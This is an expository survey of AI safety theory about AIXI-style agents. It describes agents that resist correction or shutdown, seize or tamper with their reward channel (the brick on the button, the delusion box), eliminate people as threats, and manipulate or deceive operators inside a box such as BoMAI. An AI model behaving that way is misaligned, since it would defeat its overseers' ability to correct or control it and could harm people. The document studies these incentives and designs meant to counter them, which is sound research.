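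A "realistic" agent predicts what its new policy will do and judges the results by its present goal. Any policy it adopts will continue to act optimally by that goal, at least in the situations that arise. Suppose again that 10 cycles remain, each with a reward of 0.5, and that pressing a button adds a one-time bonus of 0.1 but changes the policy so that rewards after the current cycle are 0. The ignorant agent compares 5.1 with 5 and presses the button. The realistic agent compares 0.6 with 5 and doesn't press it. A worse way to plan is to judge each future by whatever goal the agent will have by then, because the best plan is then to adopt a goal that every outcome satisfies.

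AIXI plans like the ignorant agent, so the theorem supports Armstrong's claim that it wouldn't protect its algorithm. But the positive result doesn't explain how an agent could learn to protect itself, because Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent already knows which of its actions change its policy and left learning this for later work. They also considered only changes that the agent makes itself, whereas in Armstrong's example someone else might press the button. The realistic agent also creates a new problem, since it will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly chosen goal.

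### Memories that the world can rewrite

Orseau and Ring studied memory separately in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012). They kept the agent's code safe but let the environment write the agent's entire memory, so in each cycle the agent remembers only what the environment output in the previous one.

An agent can detect some forged memories by looking for recorded actions that its policy would never choose after the preceding observations. But the environment can make changes that this test misses. For example, it can let the memory grow for a while, delete the latest part, change the last remaining observation, and let the agent continue from there. Every recorded action still matches the policy. Orseau and Ring proved that the number of such alterations can grow in proportion to elapsed time.

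A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argued that it wouldn't protect a reward maximizer. In some environments such an agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable. The environment can then calculate what the agent would have done in a different past, and write a complete false history of the right length. It can also alternate between two histories forever. Encryption isn't a general solution, because many environments give the agent no way to encrypt its memory.

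They expected an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward to be harder to fool. They argued that because its actions remain unpredictable, an environment could alter its memory only a finite number of times without leaving evidence. They supported these claims about particular agents with arguments, not full proofs. The environment they considered is still a much more capable forger than the one Armstrong had in mind, whose mistakes would let AIXI notice that something was wrong.

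The paper also proves that some environments require random behavior. In its example, an agent chooses between two levers in an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. The environment records which lever the agent pulls in the second cycle. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent pulls the other lever, and otherwise gives 0 and resets the memory again. A deterministic agent always acts the same way in the same memory state, so it keeps pulling the same lever and never receives a reward. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin receives an average reward of 1/2 per cycle. AIXI is deterministic, so it would do worse than the random agent.

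Orseau and Ring then tried to define an agent that knows its memory may be false. Such an agent doesn't know how many cycles have passed. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do next, but when it makes that next choice it won't know the past either, and will have to consider every way it could have reached its memory state. They avoided this endless regress by giving equal weight to every sequence of actions the agent might have taken.

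For instance, suppose the agent finds 20 ones in its memory. An environment that copies the agent's actions would produce this memory for only one of about a million possible action sequences. An environment that always writes ones would produce it for all of them, so the memory is strong evidence for the second environment. But a different weighting would give different odds, and Orseau and Ring suspected that there might be no single correct way to assign them.

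In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said the usual separation of agent and environment is safe to assume only if the agent's brain is unbreakable and nothing outside can affect how it works. Otherwise, the agent may not compute as it expects to. Orseau thought that future AI systems would face huge numbers of attempts to modify them, so their designers shouldn't treat code and memory as safe.

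### Recalculating past choices

AIXI overlooks Armstrong's goal-reversing button because it remembers the action its machine carried out rather than the one it would normally have chosen. Wyeth and Hutter devised a version of AIXI without this weakness after a long disagreement about the anvil problem. Hutter insisted that AIXI wouldn't drop an anvil on its head, since people got along well enough while believing in immaterial souls. Wyeth pointed out that a person with electrodes in their brain can notice a change in their behavior and infer that thinking is physical. They disagreed about whether AIXI could make the same discovery until they realized they were using different definitions.

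If we define AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward, we specify what it does in every history that the policy can produce, but not what it does after something has made it act differently. When we apply Hutter's formula to a history with such a deviation, we take the recorded actions as given. Wyeth compared this to taking over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly, since the friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the rules of the game.

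The other version, off-policy AIXI, ignores the recorded actions. It uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen in each cycle, starting from the first. If eₜ is the percept in cycle t, the recalculated actions are:

```
a*₁ = AIXI(empty history)
a*ₜ = AIXI(a*₁ e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁)
```

The agent can still learn what its body did if its camera shows it. If Armstrong's button is down for ten cycles and then comes up again, ordinary AIXI finds ten 0s and ten lost Grues in its record and sees nothing wrong. Off-policy AIXI calculates that it would have output 1 each time, yet it lost ten Grues. It can explain this with a program in which a 1 creates a Grue unless the button is down, which gives it a reason to keep the button up.

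Wyeth later named this agent hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation. He illustrated it with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back in, expecting to behave properly each time. Hardened AIXI could learn that it misbehaves in those rooms and stay out.

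Wyeth proved that hardened AIXI with corrupted actions earns exactly as much reward as ordinary AIXI would if the corruption were part of the environment. In that environment, AIXI outputs the action it chose, and something outside the agent changes the action before it takes effect. If the corruption is computable, one of AIXI's hypotheses describes it, so AIXI can learn about it like any other fact about the world.

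Wyeth argued that this could solve the anvil problem with some help from engineers, who would first interfere with the agent's brain in harmless ways. The agent would learn how physical changes to the brain corrupt its actions, and could infer that an anvil would corrupt them permanently, perhaps leaving it with no further reward. It wouldn't have to believe that the brain produces its choices.

A program that simulates the brain might also explain the robot's behavior without using the agent's choices, as in Christiano's despair argument. Wyeth expected such programs to do worse because they would predict an undisturbed brain's decisions imperfectly, while recalculation gives them exactly.

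The theorem doesn't show that the agent will learn in time. Like ordinary AIXI, the hardened version can enter a deadly trap before it has evidence of the danger. Wyeth's step from harmless interference to a falling anvil also relies on an informal argument about which programs would gain weight.

Recalculation also requires an intact program and an accurate record of percepts, which a forger like Orseau and Ring's could change. If someone permanently reverses the agent's goal, it will recalculate its past with the new goal and find that it would always have chosen to destroy Grues. It will then treat its earlier, correct behavior as the corruption, and may guard the button to keep it pressed.

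A real machine would face another difficulty, because it could only approximate AIXI. With more computing power, it might recalculate its past choices and get better answers. The old choices would then look corrupted, and the machine might conclude that seeking more computing power reduces corruption. Wyeth couldn't prove this, because the approximations might not improve steadily. A reader observed that an agent may find it easier to predict the effects of damage than the effects of an upgrade that makes it much more intelligent. Wyeth agreed that it is an open question whether this version of AIXI would seek more computing power.

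## Seizing the reward signal

Yudkowsky told Armstrong that AIXI would take over its reward channel if it could, repeating one of the oldest complaints about Hutter's agent. AIXI's formula adds up the numbers that arrive through the reward channel, regardless of their source. If a teacher presses a button to reward AIXI for making paperclips, AIXI makes paperclips only as long as that is the best way to get the button pressed, and putting a brick on the button might work better.

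Critics say an artificial agent is wireheading if it gets high readings by tampering with its reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted the signal to measure. The idea goes back to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward center of its own brain. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares this experiment with the behavior of artificial agents.

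### From reward to control

In a real machine, a device produces AIXI's rewards and sends them down a wire. The device is part of the environment that AIXI acts on. If AIXI learns that a plan would give it control of the device, and that control would bring more total reward than carrying on with the task, it will follow the plan.

A LessWrong commenter illustrated this in 2012 with a robot that gets a high reward when its camera shows a happy puppy. In a bare laboratory, the robot's best option is to follow the puppy around. If it also has a printer and some tape, it can print a picture of a happy puppy and stick it to the camera.

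Another commenter objected that optimizers don't work like this. A program searching for a proof of a theorem never switches to an easier theorem, because it searches only over proofs. The first commenter replied that the robot keeps its reward function and changes only the input. That answers the objection for AIXI, which needs no special action to rewrite its goal. Its hypotheses include an environment program that returns the maximum reward forever after a certain sequence of actions.

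It is less certain that AIXI would learn that tampering increases its reward. Until it has tampered with the wire, its data fit both programs in which the reward is whatever the teacher decides and programs in which the reward is whatever the wire carries. Only the second kind predicts a gain from tampering. Whether AIXI tries it depends on the programs' weights and on how much reward it would lose if the attempt failed.

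Good behavior early on wouldn't show that an agent would remain safe, either. One LessWrong writer had suggested that a sensible AI would ask for clarification and permission. Another answered that a young AIXI-like agent would do so if people typed "Bad AI!" whenever it displeased them, because asking would be its only way to avoid the message. The same writer added that the agent could stop them from typing once it was powerful enough.

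### What Hutter accepted

The argument is older than Yudkowsky's best-known versions of it. The LessWrong reader who looked for his critique of AIXI in 2011 remembered putting the reward argument to Hutter in 2002 and getting no response. In October 2004, a correspondent wrote to Yudkowsky about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the change is an improvement. The correspondent complained that its designers could define its goal carelessly, a problem "inherited from AIXI". Yudkowsky replied in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* that this was the whole problem of Friendly AI, his term for AI that is reliably good for people.

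He applied the point to AIXI's rewards in a message to SL4 in January 2005. He argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users couldn't rely on the channel to train it to do what they wanted. The brick example came later, in the talk by Roko that a LessWrong reader had mistaken for one of Yudkowsky's.

Tim Tyler, who had imagined a robot digging into its own brain, extended the argument beyond reward signals in *The Wirehead Problem*. Money is supposed to motivate useful work, but it also motivates bank robbery and counterfeiting. A superintelligence that had to cool the planet by minimizing thermometer readings might put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Tyler thought that to resist such shortcuts, an agent must judge any change to its goals by its present goals, and those goals must accurately represent the state of the world that its designers want. AIXI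 fails the second condition by definition, because its goal is to maximize the reward signal itself.

In 2012, Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realized, after talking with people from the Singularity Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Yudkowsky was replying to a critique of the institute by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A LessWrong member who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, and Hutter answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

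Carl Shulman, who had contributed to Yudkowsky's article, remembered overhearing a conversation at a Singularity Summit that began in disagreement and ended in agreement, but the other person was Schmidhuber, not Hutter. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have misremembered, though he thought Hutter tended to become unconvinced again. He still recalled Hutter responding to the concern with a variant of AIXI that discounts the future extremely steeply. This agent would stay in its box pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds.

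Hutter's writing from the period only partly supports Yudkowsky. In a passage on embodied robots in an exposition dated January 2003, Hutter warned that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He considered this a problem with any superhuman intelligence, not AIXI in particular. Where there are no people to manipulate, he wrote, AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly, but it would "probably resist" because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs.

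Hutter's reply works only if hacking the reward signal shortens the agent's life or otherwise reduces its future reward, because survival matters to AIXI only as a means to reward. Suppose AIXI has 10 cycles left and expects 0.5 per cycle from honest work, for a total of 5. If hacking brings 1 per cycle but destroys the machine after three cycles, AIXI should resist, since 3 is less than 5. If the machine lasts for six cycles or more, AIXI should hack.

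The New Atlantis (2009), covering Hutter's talk at that year's Singularity Summit, described a formalism for working out whether an advanced intelligence would like drugs or suicide. According to a LessWrong commenter, Hutter said at a 2010 conference that he could prove in some cases, but not all, that wireheading wouldn't happen.

Hutter's later papers are much closer to the critics' position. Everitt and Hutter (2016) wrote that reinforcement learners have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, and proposed a value-learning agent as an alternative. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) wrote in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to intervene in its own reward, and that this follows straightforwardly from maximizing reward. They also described such an agent neutralizing threats, meaning people. Yudkowsky was apparently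 wrong about what Hutter had said by 2012, but Hutter co-wrote a paper with much the same conclusion in 2020.

Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about reinforcement learning on the mailing lists, also changed his mind. He had proposed an AI that would learn to recognize long-term life satisfaction in people and use it as reinforcement. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he acknowledged that such an AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a case of the general problem Hutter and Dewey had described.

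### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the argument in 2011, in the same paper in which they let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They split the world into an inner environment and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent's senses. In each cycle, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The inner environment, which can't read the program, produces an observation. The box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

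Ring and Orseau then asked what four agents would do with the box. All four plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged by its observations | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes |
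| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as possible | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. How confident it must be that the box exists depends on how well it is doing already. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r the average reward per cycle that it expects without using one. If it tries to use the box, the box works with probability P and gives it 1. In the worst case, it gets nothing if there is no box. If it doesn't try, it gets r in worlds with a box, and at best 1 in worlds without one. So, per cycle:

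```
Try the box:   value is at least P × 1
Don't try:     value is at most  P × r + (1 − P) × 1

Trying is better once  P > P × r + 1 − P
which means            P > 1 / (2 − r)
```

An agent that expects no reward without the box will therefore use it once P exceeds 1/2. The threshold is 2/3 for an agent that expects 0.5 and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. Giving the agent high rewards for honest work delays wireheading but prevents it only if honest work already brings the maximum reward.

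These figures are upper limits, because they rest on the worst case for trying the box and the best case for not trying it. A real attempt might lose the agent very little reward. Suppose the agent has 10 cycles left, a failed attempt loses it one cycle's reward, and one attempt is enough to show whether the box works. Trying is then worth P×10 + (1−P)×9r, compared with 10r for never trying.

| Expected reward without the box | Ring and Orseau's threshold | Threshold if failure costs one cycle in 10 |
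| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | Any probability above 0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 47% |

With 1,000 cycles left, even the agent that expects a reward of 0.9 per cycle will test an idea about its reward channel if the idea has more than about a 0.9% chance of being right. A long horizon makes AIXI willing to test unlikely ideas because it has more cycles in which to use what it learns, which is also why it pulled the unpromising lever when it had a second cycle left.

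The goal-seeking agent has a stronger incentive to act quickly, because its value for reaching the goal halves with every cycle it takes. If reaching the goal without the box takes 10 cycles, but the box can produce the observations that count as success in 3, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show it something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from a box that prints what the agent has told it to print, so it goes back to the inner environment, where there is more to learn.

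Unlike a drug user, a reinforcement-learning agent such as AIXI can still see the world and reason as well as before, because it can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them. Hibbard also thought the box was exactly analogous to the rat's wire only for reward-driven agents, since the others have no reward signal. AIXI is therefore the clearest case of a wirehead.

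Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and distinguished these from theorems and proofs. They assumed that the agent had already explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument required, so the paper shows what AIXI would do once it believed in the box, but not that an ordinary AIXI would come to believe in one. Ring and Orseau recommended the knowledge-seeking agent as the best basis for general AI because it alone behaves as designed. But it is designed only to learn, and their argument doesn't show that it would be safe for whatever it wants to learn about.

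### A wirehead that can die

The agents described so far had nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then considered a simplified case in which an agent with the box also risks losing its code. The agent already knows how its world works. Its program can be only its original code or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box return a reward of 0.

As long as its original code runs, the agent sets the box to 1 and gets the maximum reward of 1. If the environment has replaced the code with the simpleton, the reward is 0. Ring and Orseau had defined a survival agent as one whose utility is 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise. The two agents assign the same value to each future, so their optimal behavior is the same.

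The equivalence depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If it left the reward at 1, the agent would lose no reward by becoming a simpleton, so it would have no reason to resist. Ring and Orseau still drew a broader conclusion from this special case, that once an agent gets full reward without working for it, the main thing it can improve is how long the reward lasts.

A survival agent may be cautious. In one of Ring and Orseau's environments, choosing action 0 makes the world delete the agent's program for one step. After learning this, the agent never chooses action 0 again, so it wouldn't notice if the action later became harmless. An agent like this might hide from danger instead of confronting it. Ring and Orseau listed hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as options for a goal-seeking agent that wanted a safe place to use its box.

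### What happens after the seizure

Some readers expected a wireheaded AIXI to be harmless. One LessWrong sceptic thought the mathematics did not distinguish between inventing things and sitting quietly in a corner enjoying the reward, and that sitting in the corner looked like the simpler solution. Another supposed that AIXI would try to get its button pressed once, not to keep it pressed. A third commenter corrected this by pointing to Hutter's definition, in which the agent maximizes the sum of all future rewards.

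Daniel Dewey addressed the same intuition in a footnote to his 2011 paper on agents that learn what to value. Pleasure tends to satisfy people and make them less active, but an agent that hacks its rewards would keep acting to secure future reward, and resources would help it do so. Tyler made a similar point about heroin addicts, who have short-circuited their pleasure centers but still need money for the next dose, which can lead them to crime.

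An agent that already has the maximum reward can still gain a lot by removing an outside threat. Suppose 1,000 cycles remain, each worth 1, and after every cycle there is a 0.1% chance that somebody switches the agent off for good. Its expected total is about 632, and removing the danger would raise this to 1,000. With only five cycles left, the same danger lowers the expected total by only about 0.01. This is the appeal of the steeply discounted agent that Yudkowsky remembered, which hardly cares about anything that would take longer than a few seconds.

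But a small incentive can still determine what a wirehead does. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent can program the box and still take an ordinary action. Once the box delivers the maximum reward, the agent can use every ordinary action to protect it without giving up any reward. If one action reduces the danger even slightly within the agent's horizon, the agent prefers it.

The commenter with the puppy example imagined that an asteroid was due to destroy AIXI's machine in 2036. AIXI would design an interceptor, perhaps take over some factories to build it, and then return to its maximum reward. The commenter then asked readers to imagine that a person planned to unplug AIXI in 2013.

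The sceptics replied that this argument had not been proved. One wrote that Hutter's formalism has no action for changing the input wires or the machine, so the argument relied on an unstated premise from outside the formalism. Shulman agreed that nobody had proved what a real, embedded version of AIXI would do. He credited Yudkowsky with the informal argument. He said that the first formal results, which he called trivial, came from researchers outside the institute, at the 2011 conference where Ring and Orseau presented their paper.

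The demand for proof was fair, though some of the missing premises are harder to establish than others. AIXI's definition implies that it would prefer a secure maximum reward to a smaller one earned honestly. The conclusion that it would harm people needs three more premises, which depend on the world as well as on AIXI: it can take control, it regards people as a threat to its reward, and fighting them works better than hiding or keeping them happy.

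### Takeover and the anvil

The critics also seemed to make incompatible predictions, that AIXI would defend itself against anyone who might switch it off and that it would drop an anvil on its own processor because it doesn't know it has one. Yudkowsky made both predictions in one paragraph of his 2012 reply, saying that AIXI would try to control its reward channel and that it "may drop an anvil on its own head".

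Yudkowsky had treated the latter as the more important practical fact in a 2011 predictions thread. A reader asked him whether MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learned to play simple games such as Pac-Man, counted as general AI. He called it a very silly one that would eventually try the anvil if it had vast computing power. Another reader called this a nice failsafe. Some LessWrong members concluded that Yudkowsky no longer regarded AIXI as a serious threat.

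One sceptic used the anvil argument against the asteroid story, arguing that AIXI has no reason to stop the asteroid because it can imagine its physical machine being destroyed and still imagine itself calculating rewards afterward. The story's author pointed out that the asteroid would also destroy the equipment that delivers AIXI's input. As with an anvil that flattens the whole robot, losing that input can give AIXI a reason to act even if it knows nothing about processors.

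This removes much of the tension, because AIXI can predict the loss from damage to its reward channel. An AIXI that relied on Dai's program, in which its actions reach the motors without passing through the processor, might fight anyone who reached for its reward wire but ignore someone drilling into its processor. It might also protect its power supply, as Armstrong argued.

Both predictions can be true of the same machine, so the order of events matters a great deal. AIXI might wreck itself while it is still weak, perhaps by searching inside its own casing for the reward wire. It might also secure the reward channel first and destroy itself much later, after it had harmed people. The anvil argument includes no estimate of how long AIXI would last, so nobody could rely on self-destruction as a failsafe. The argument does undermine any confident claim that AIXI would hold on to power. Ring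 and Orseau's survival result doesn't restore that confidence, because their mortal agent, unlike AIXI, has its own code in its model of the world.

### Keeping the incentive in a room

Later formal work started from the seizure argument. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how its reward is provided. In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues had tried to design an agent that would not, which they called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

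BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. It runs in separate episodes and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, and the reward for any remaining cycles is 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the operator has left. By then it has already received all the reward it was trying to maximize, so power outside the room is useless to it. Like Hutter's steeply discounted agent, BoMAI is shortsighted, but the door also ensures that nothing it causes outside can increase its reward before the episode ends.

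BoMAI has to learn how its world works and may learn something false, so a correct plan of the room isn't enough. Cohen and colleagues described an agent unsure whether the reward that counts is the one the operator typed or the one stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both ideas fit the evidence. An agent that believed the stored number counted might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change that number.

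As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues proposed a prior that penalizes memory use. A model of the world can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of cells during one, and each extra cell multiplies the model's weight by a factor β below 1. If β is 1/2, a model that needs 30 more cells than another starts with about a billionth of the other's weight from this factor alone. A model in which actions affect the same episode's reward through the outside world must track that world during the episode. They assumed that any sufficiently accurate model of this kind needs more memory than the true model. Under that assumption, they proved that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using such models approaches 1.

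They also proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over during its exploratory episodes, and that these episodes become rare. Their evidence for the memory assumption was modest. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. BoMAI is as impractical as AIXI, and the guarantee applies only in the long run.

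The design limits where BoMAI would seek power, but it doesn't make the task itself BoMAI's goal. If the reward button were in the room, BoMAI would still have an incentive to put a brick on it. The paper acknowledges that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, correct or not. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that it would still hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward, if that were possible. Cohen and colleagues argued that deception inside the room isn't an existential danger, so people could discover faulty answers and adjust their methods, for instance by asking BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal.

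### Agents that don't pursue reward

All of these arguments concern agents that calculate expected reward and choose the action that maximizes it. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that systems trained by reward need not work this way. Training uses reward to change a system, and the changed system may pursue something other than reward, or have no definite goal.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* separates the two roles with an imaginary agent and a demon. The agent acts on desires about things in its own model of the world. The demon compares those desires with a reward function, which is in the outside world, and keeps adjusting the desires to match. Together they form a system that maximizes reward, but the agent chooses the actions, and it follows its desires. In 2026, de Font Reaulx similarly distinguished between reward as a signal for updating and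 reward as what an agent tries to achieve, in the case of natural agents.

Suppose the puppy-following robot works this way, and training has made it want the company of puppies. It doesn't want a photograph taped to its camera, even though the photograph would raise its reward. But if the robot happened to cover its camera with a photograph, the demon would notice the high reward and might strengthen a desire for photographs. Whether the robot becomes a wirehead then depends on what it tries during training and how quickly its desires change.

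AIXI has no desires separate from reward, because reward appears in the formula that chooses its actions. Turner's objection therefore doesn't undermine the argument about AIXI, but it does limit how far that argument extends to other systems. Anyone applying the argument to a trained system would first have to show that the system had learned to value the reward signal itself.

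## Replacing reward maximizers with value learners

Daniel Dewey, then at the Singularity Institute, proposed taking reward out of AIXI's formula to remove its incentive to seize its reward channel. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defines an agent that starts out unsure what it should value and treats its experience as evidence about what that is. The paper appeared in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), which also included Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box.

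Most of Dewey's critics were responding to a draft he had released by April 2011. After the conference in August, he reported on LessWrong that most people he had talked to understood why a powerful reward maximizer would behave badly, but almost none thought the problem was urgent or solvable. His own institute was easier to persuade, and its paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites him when it sets reward maximizers aside and considers only AIs that value states of affairs.

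### Three rules for a physical machine

Hutter's agent is a mathematical function. Dewey wanted to discuss machines, so he defined an agent implementation, a physical structure that carries out such a function as long as nothing in its environment interferes. In each cycle, the machine applies the function to the history it remembers, outputs the resulting action, and records the next observation. Its environment is the real world, which can destroy the machine or change how it works.

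Dewey compared three ways for such a machine to score an action a. Let h be the history so far and H a complete history that begins with h and a and runs to the last cycle m. The machine takes the action with the highest score.

```
Reward maximizer:      score(a) = Σ(H) P(H | h, a) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)
Fixed utility:         score(a) = Σ(H) P(H | h, a) × U(H)
Value learner:         score(a) = Σ(H) P₁(H | h, a) × Σ(U) P₂(U | H) × U(H)
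```

Even the first rule differs from AIXI's, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action. That assumption may fail for a real machine, because something could interfere with its later decisions. Dewey therefore assigned probabilities to the machine's future actions as well as its observations, an idea he credited to Peter de Blanc. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions in much the same way.

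The change can affect what the machine does. In the example with two levers, AIXI pulls Right first because it assumes it will make good use of what it learns. If Dewey's reward maximizer instead expects to choose its second lever at random, pulling Left first is worth 9.5 and pulling Right first is worth 8.5, so it pulls Left.

One LessWrong reader was disappointed by Dewey's draft because its agent, like AIXI, didn't understand that it lived in the universe it was trying to affect, and might destroy its own hardware. Another comment said the revised paper seemed to address this with agent implementations, but nobody could check whether the solution worked because Dewey had described P only as "some appropriate distribution". The comment called this a common failing in AI design, where designers leave the hard part to a component that somebody will fill in later, and acknowledged that updateless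 decision theory had the same weakness.

This objection is correct. Dewey's rule allows the machine to predict that it will stop choosing useful actions once its processor is crushed, which AIXI's formula does not. But the machine will predict this only if P makes it likely, and the paper doesn't explain how to build such a P.

### A fixed utility function

Dewey called an agent that follows the second rule an observation-utility maximizer. Its utility function U takes the whole history as input, estimates the probabilities of various real-world outcomes, and averages their utilities, weighted by probability. U must estimate how reliable the machine's sensors are, infer distant events from local observations, and distinguish any two outcomes that people value differently.

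For the robot that likes happy puppies, U could be the probability that the puppy is happy. A history in which the robot follows the puppy around and sees it wagging its tail might score 0.9. In another history, the robot tapes a photograph of a happy puppy over its camera. That history includes the taping, so the photograph doesn't count as evidence that the puppy is happy, and U is perhaps 0.3, the estimated probability for a puppy that nobody is looking after.

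Dewey concluded that such an agent has no motive to rewrite U, falsify its own memories or fool its sensors. It judges every plan by its current U, and a plan to change U will rarely score well by that standard.

Curt Welch disputed this in a Usenet thread that Tyler (2011) started under the paper's title. Welch argued that anyone who builds the agent has to build hardware that calculates U. One part of the machine then calculates a value and another picks actions to maximize it, and a clever enough machine will see that it can tamper with the first part. Welch didn't think it mattered whether designers called that part "agent" or "environment".

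Dewey replied that his agent judges plans by its present U, not by the number its hardware will produce. Suppose it considers replacing U with a function that returns 100 for every history. The plan scores 100 if the agent goes by the predicted output of its hardware, but might score 2 if it runs the present U on the predicted history. Dewey's formula requires the second calculation, so Welch's argument fails against it. The argument still applies to a machine that learns, by trial and error, to do whatever makes its value calculator read high. Everitt and colleagues later drew the same distinction in their work on self-modification.

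Tyler took a position between the two. He expected machines like Dewey's to wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he thought putting the evaluator inside the agent made some difference. Designers can then specify the goal directly, whereas a reward maximizer has to work it out from a signal. Welch suggested entangling the value calculator so thoroughly with the rest of the machine that an agent would break itself before it could collect the false reward.

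An agent that fools its own sensors is a harder case. One LessWrong commenter expected Dewey's agent to put a video screen in front of its cameras and show itself whatever scored highest under U. Because this differs from tampering directly with a utility register, the commenter proposed a separate name, "The Pornography Problem". Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box in the same way.

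Dewey answered that a properly designed U would detect the tampering from the history and disregard the cameras. That works if U can identify tampering from the history. But U contains its own model of how actions affect sensors, while the agent predicts the future with P, which improves as the agent learns. If P comes to include a method of tampering that U's designers never considered, such as distorting the camera with a magnet, the agent can find a history that U misjudges. Another commenter asked how anyone would tell a system to maximize temperature itself rather than some perception of it. Dewey conceded in that discussion that his account of wireheading was clearly unconvincing. His published argument shows what a good U would do but doesn't explain how to write one.

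### Whether the two kinds of agent really differ

Tyler and Bill Hibbard argued that a reward maximizer could do anything Dewey's agent could. Tyler imagined giving a reward maximizer false memories of a long training period before its "birth". The memories would cover every possible sequence of observations up to some length and show which action had earned a reward after each. The agent would then behave however its designers wanted, unless that behavior involved destroying itself. This is possible in principle but laborious, because even 20 cycles with one yes-or-no observation each allow about a million sequences.

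Hibbard considered a reward maximizer whose reward is 0 in every cycle except the last, when it equals the utility that Dewey's agent would calculate from the complete history. This reward maximizer behaves identically to Dewey's agent, so Hibbard asked why Dewey's warnings about reward maximizers didn't also apply to that agent.

Dewey replied that rewards in Hutter's framework come from the environment, as part of the agent's observations, so an agent whose rewards are defined as a mathematical expression is not a reward maximizer.

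The two agents differ in substance if an outside device calculates U and sends the result to the agent as a reward. They make the same choices as long as the device works, but they evaluate a plan to seize it differently. The reward maximizer counts the forged reward, while Dewey's agent counts only the value U gives to a history that includes the forgery. If the agent's own formula calculates U, there is no reward signal to forge, but then Hibbard has described Dewey's agent under another name.

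Dewey's draft also made the opposite claim, that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer by giving utility 1 to whatever the agent would do anyway. One critic objected that this only uses the agent to simulate itself and labels its actions. The objection is fair, since a utility function built this way can't help anyone design or predict the agent.

### Learning which utility function is right

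A fixed utility function U has to be complete before the machine starts. Rewards were appealing partly because people could put an agent to work without first writing down exactly what they wanted, and Dewey's third rule is meant to restore that advantage. Designers supply a pool of candidate utility functions and P₂, which gives the probability of each candidate after any given history and so determines what counts as evidence about the goal.

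The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver your sandwich to either your home or your office. To add numbers to the example, suppose one candidate utility function gives 1 if the sandwich reaches your home and 0 otherwise, and the other gives 1 if it reaches your office and 0 otherwise. The drone starts with probabilities of 0.6 for home and 0.4 for office. It then sees a calendar entry that would appear 90% of the time if you wanted the sandwich at the office and 20% if you wanted it at home.

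| Candidate | Before | Chance of the entry | Product | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Office | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Given the calendar, flying home scores 0.25×1 + 0.75×0 = 0.25 and flying to the office scores 0.75, so the drone goes to the office. Without the calendar, it would have flown home, with a score of 0.6.

The rule also gives the drone a reason to look at the calendar. The entry appears with probability 0.48, in which case the drone scores 0.75. If it does not appear, the probability of home rises to about 0.92, and the drone flies there. The average score after looking is 0.84, so looking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.24. The drone values the calendar entry only as information, whereas a reward maximizer treats each reward as an end in itself.

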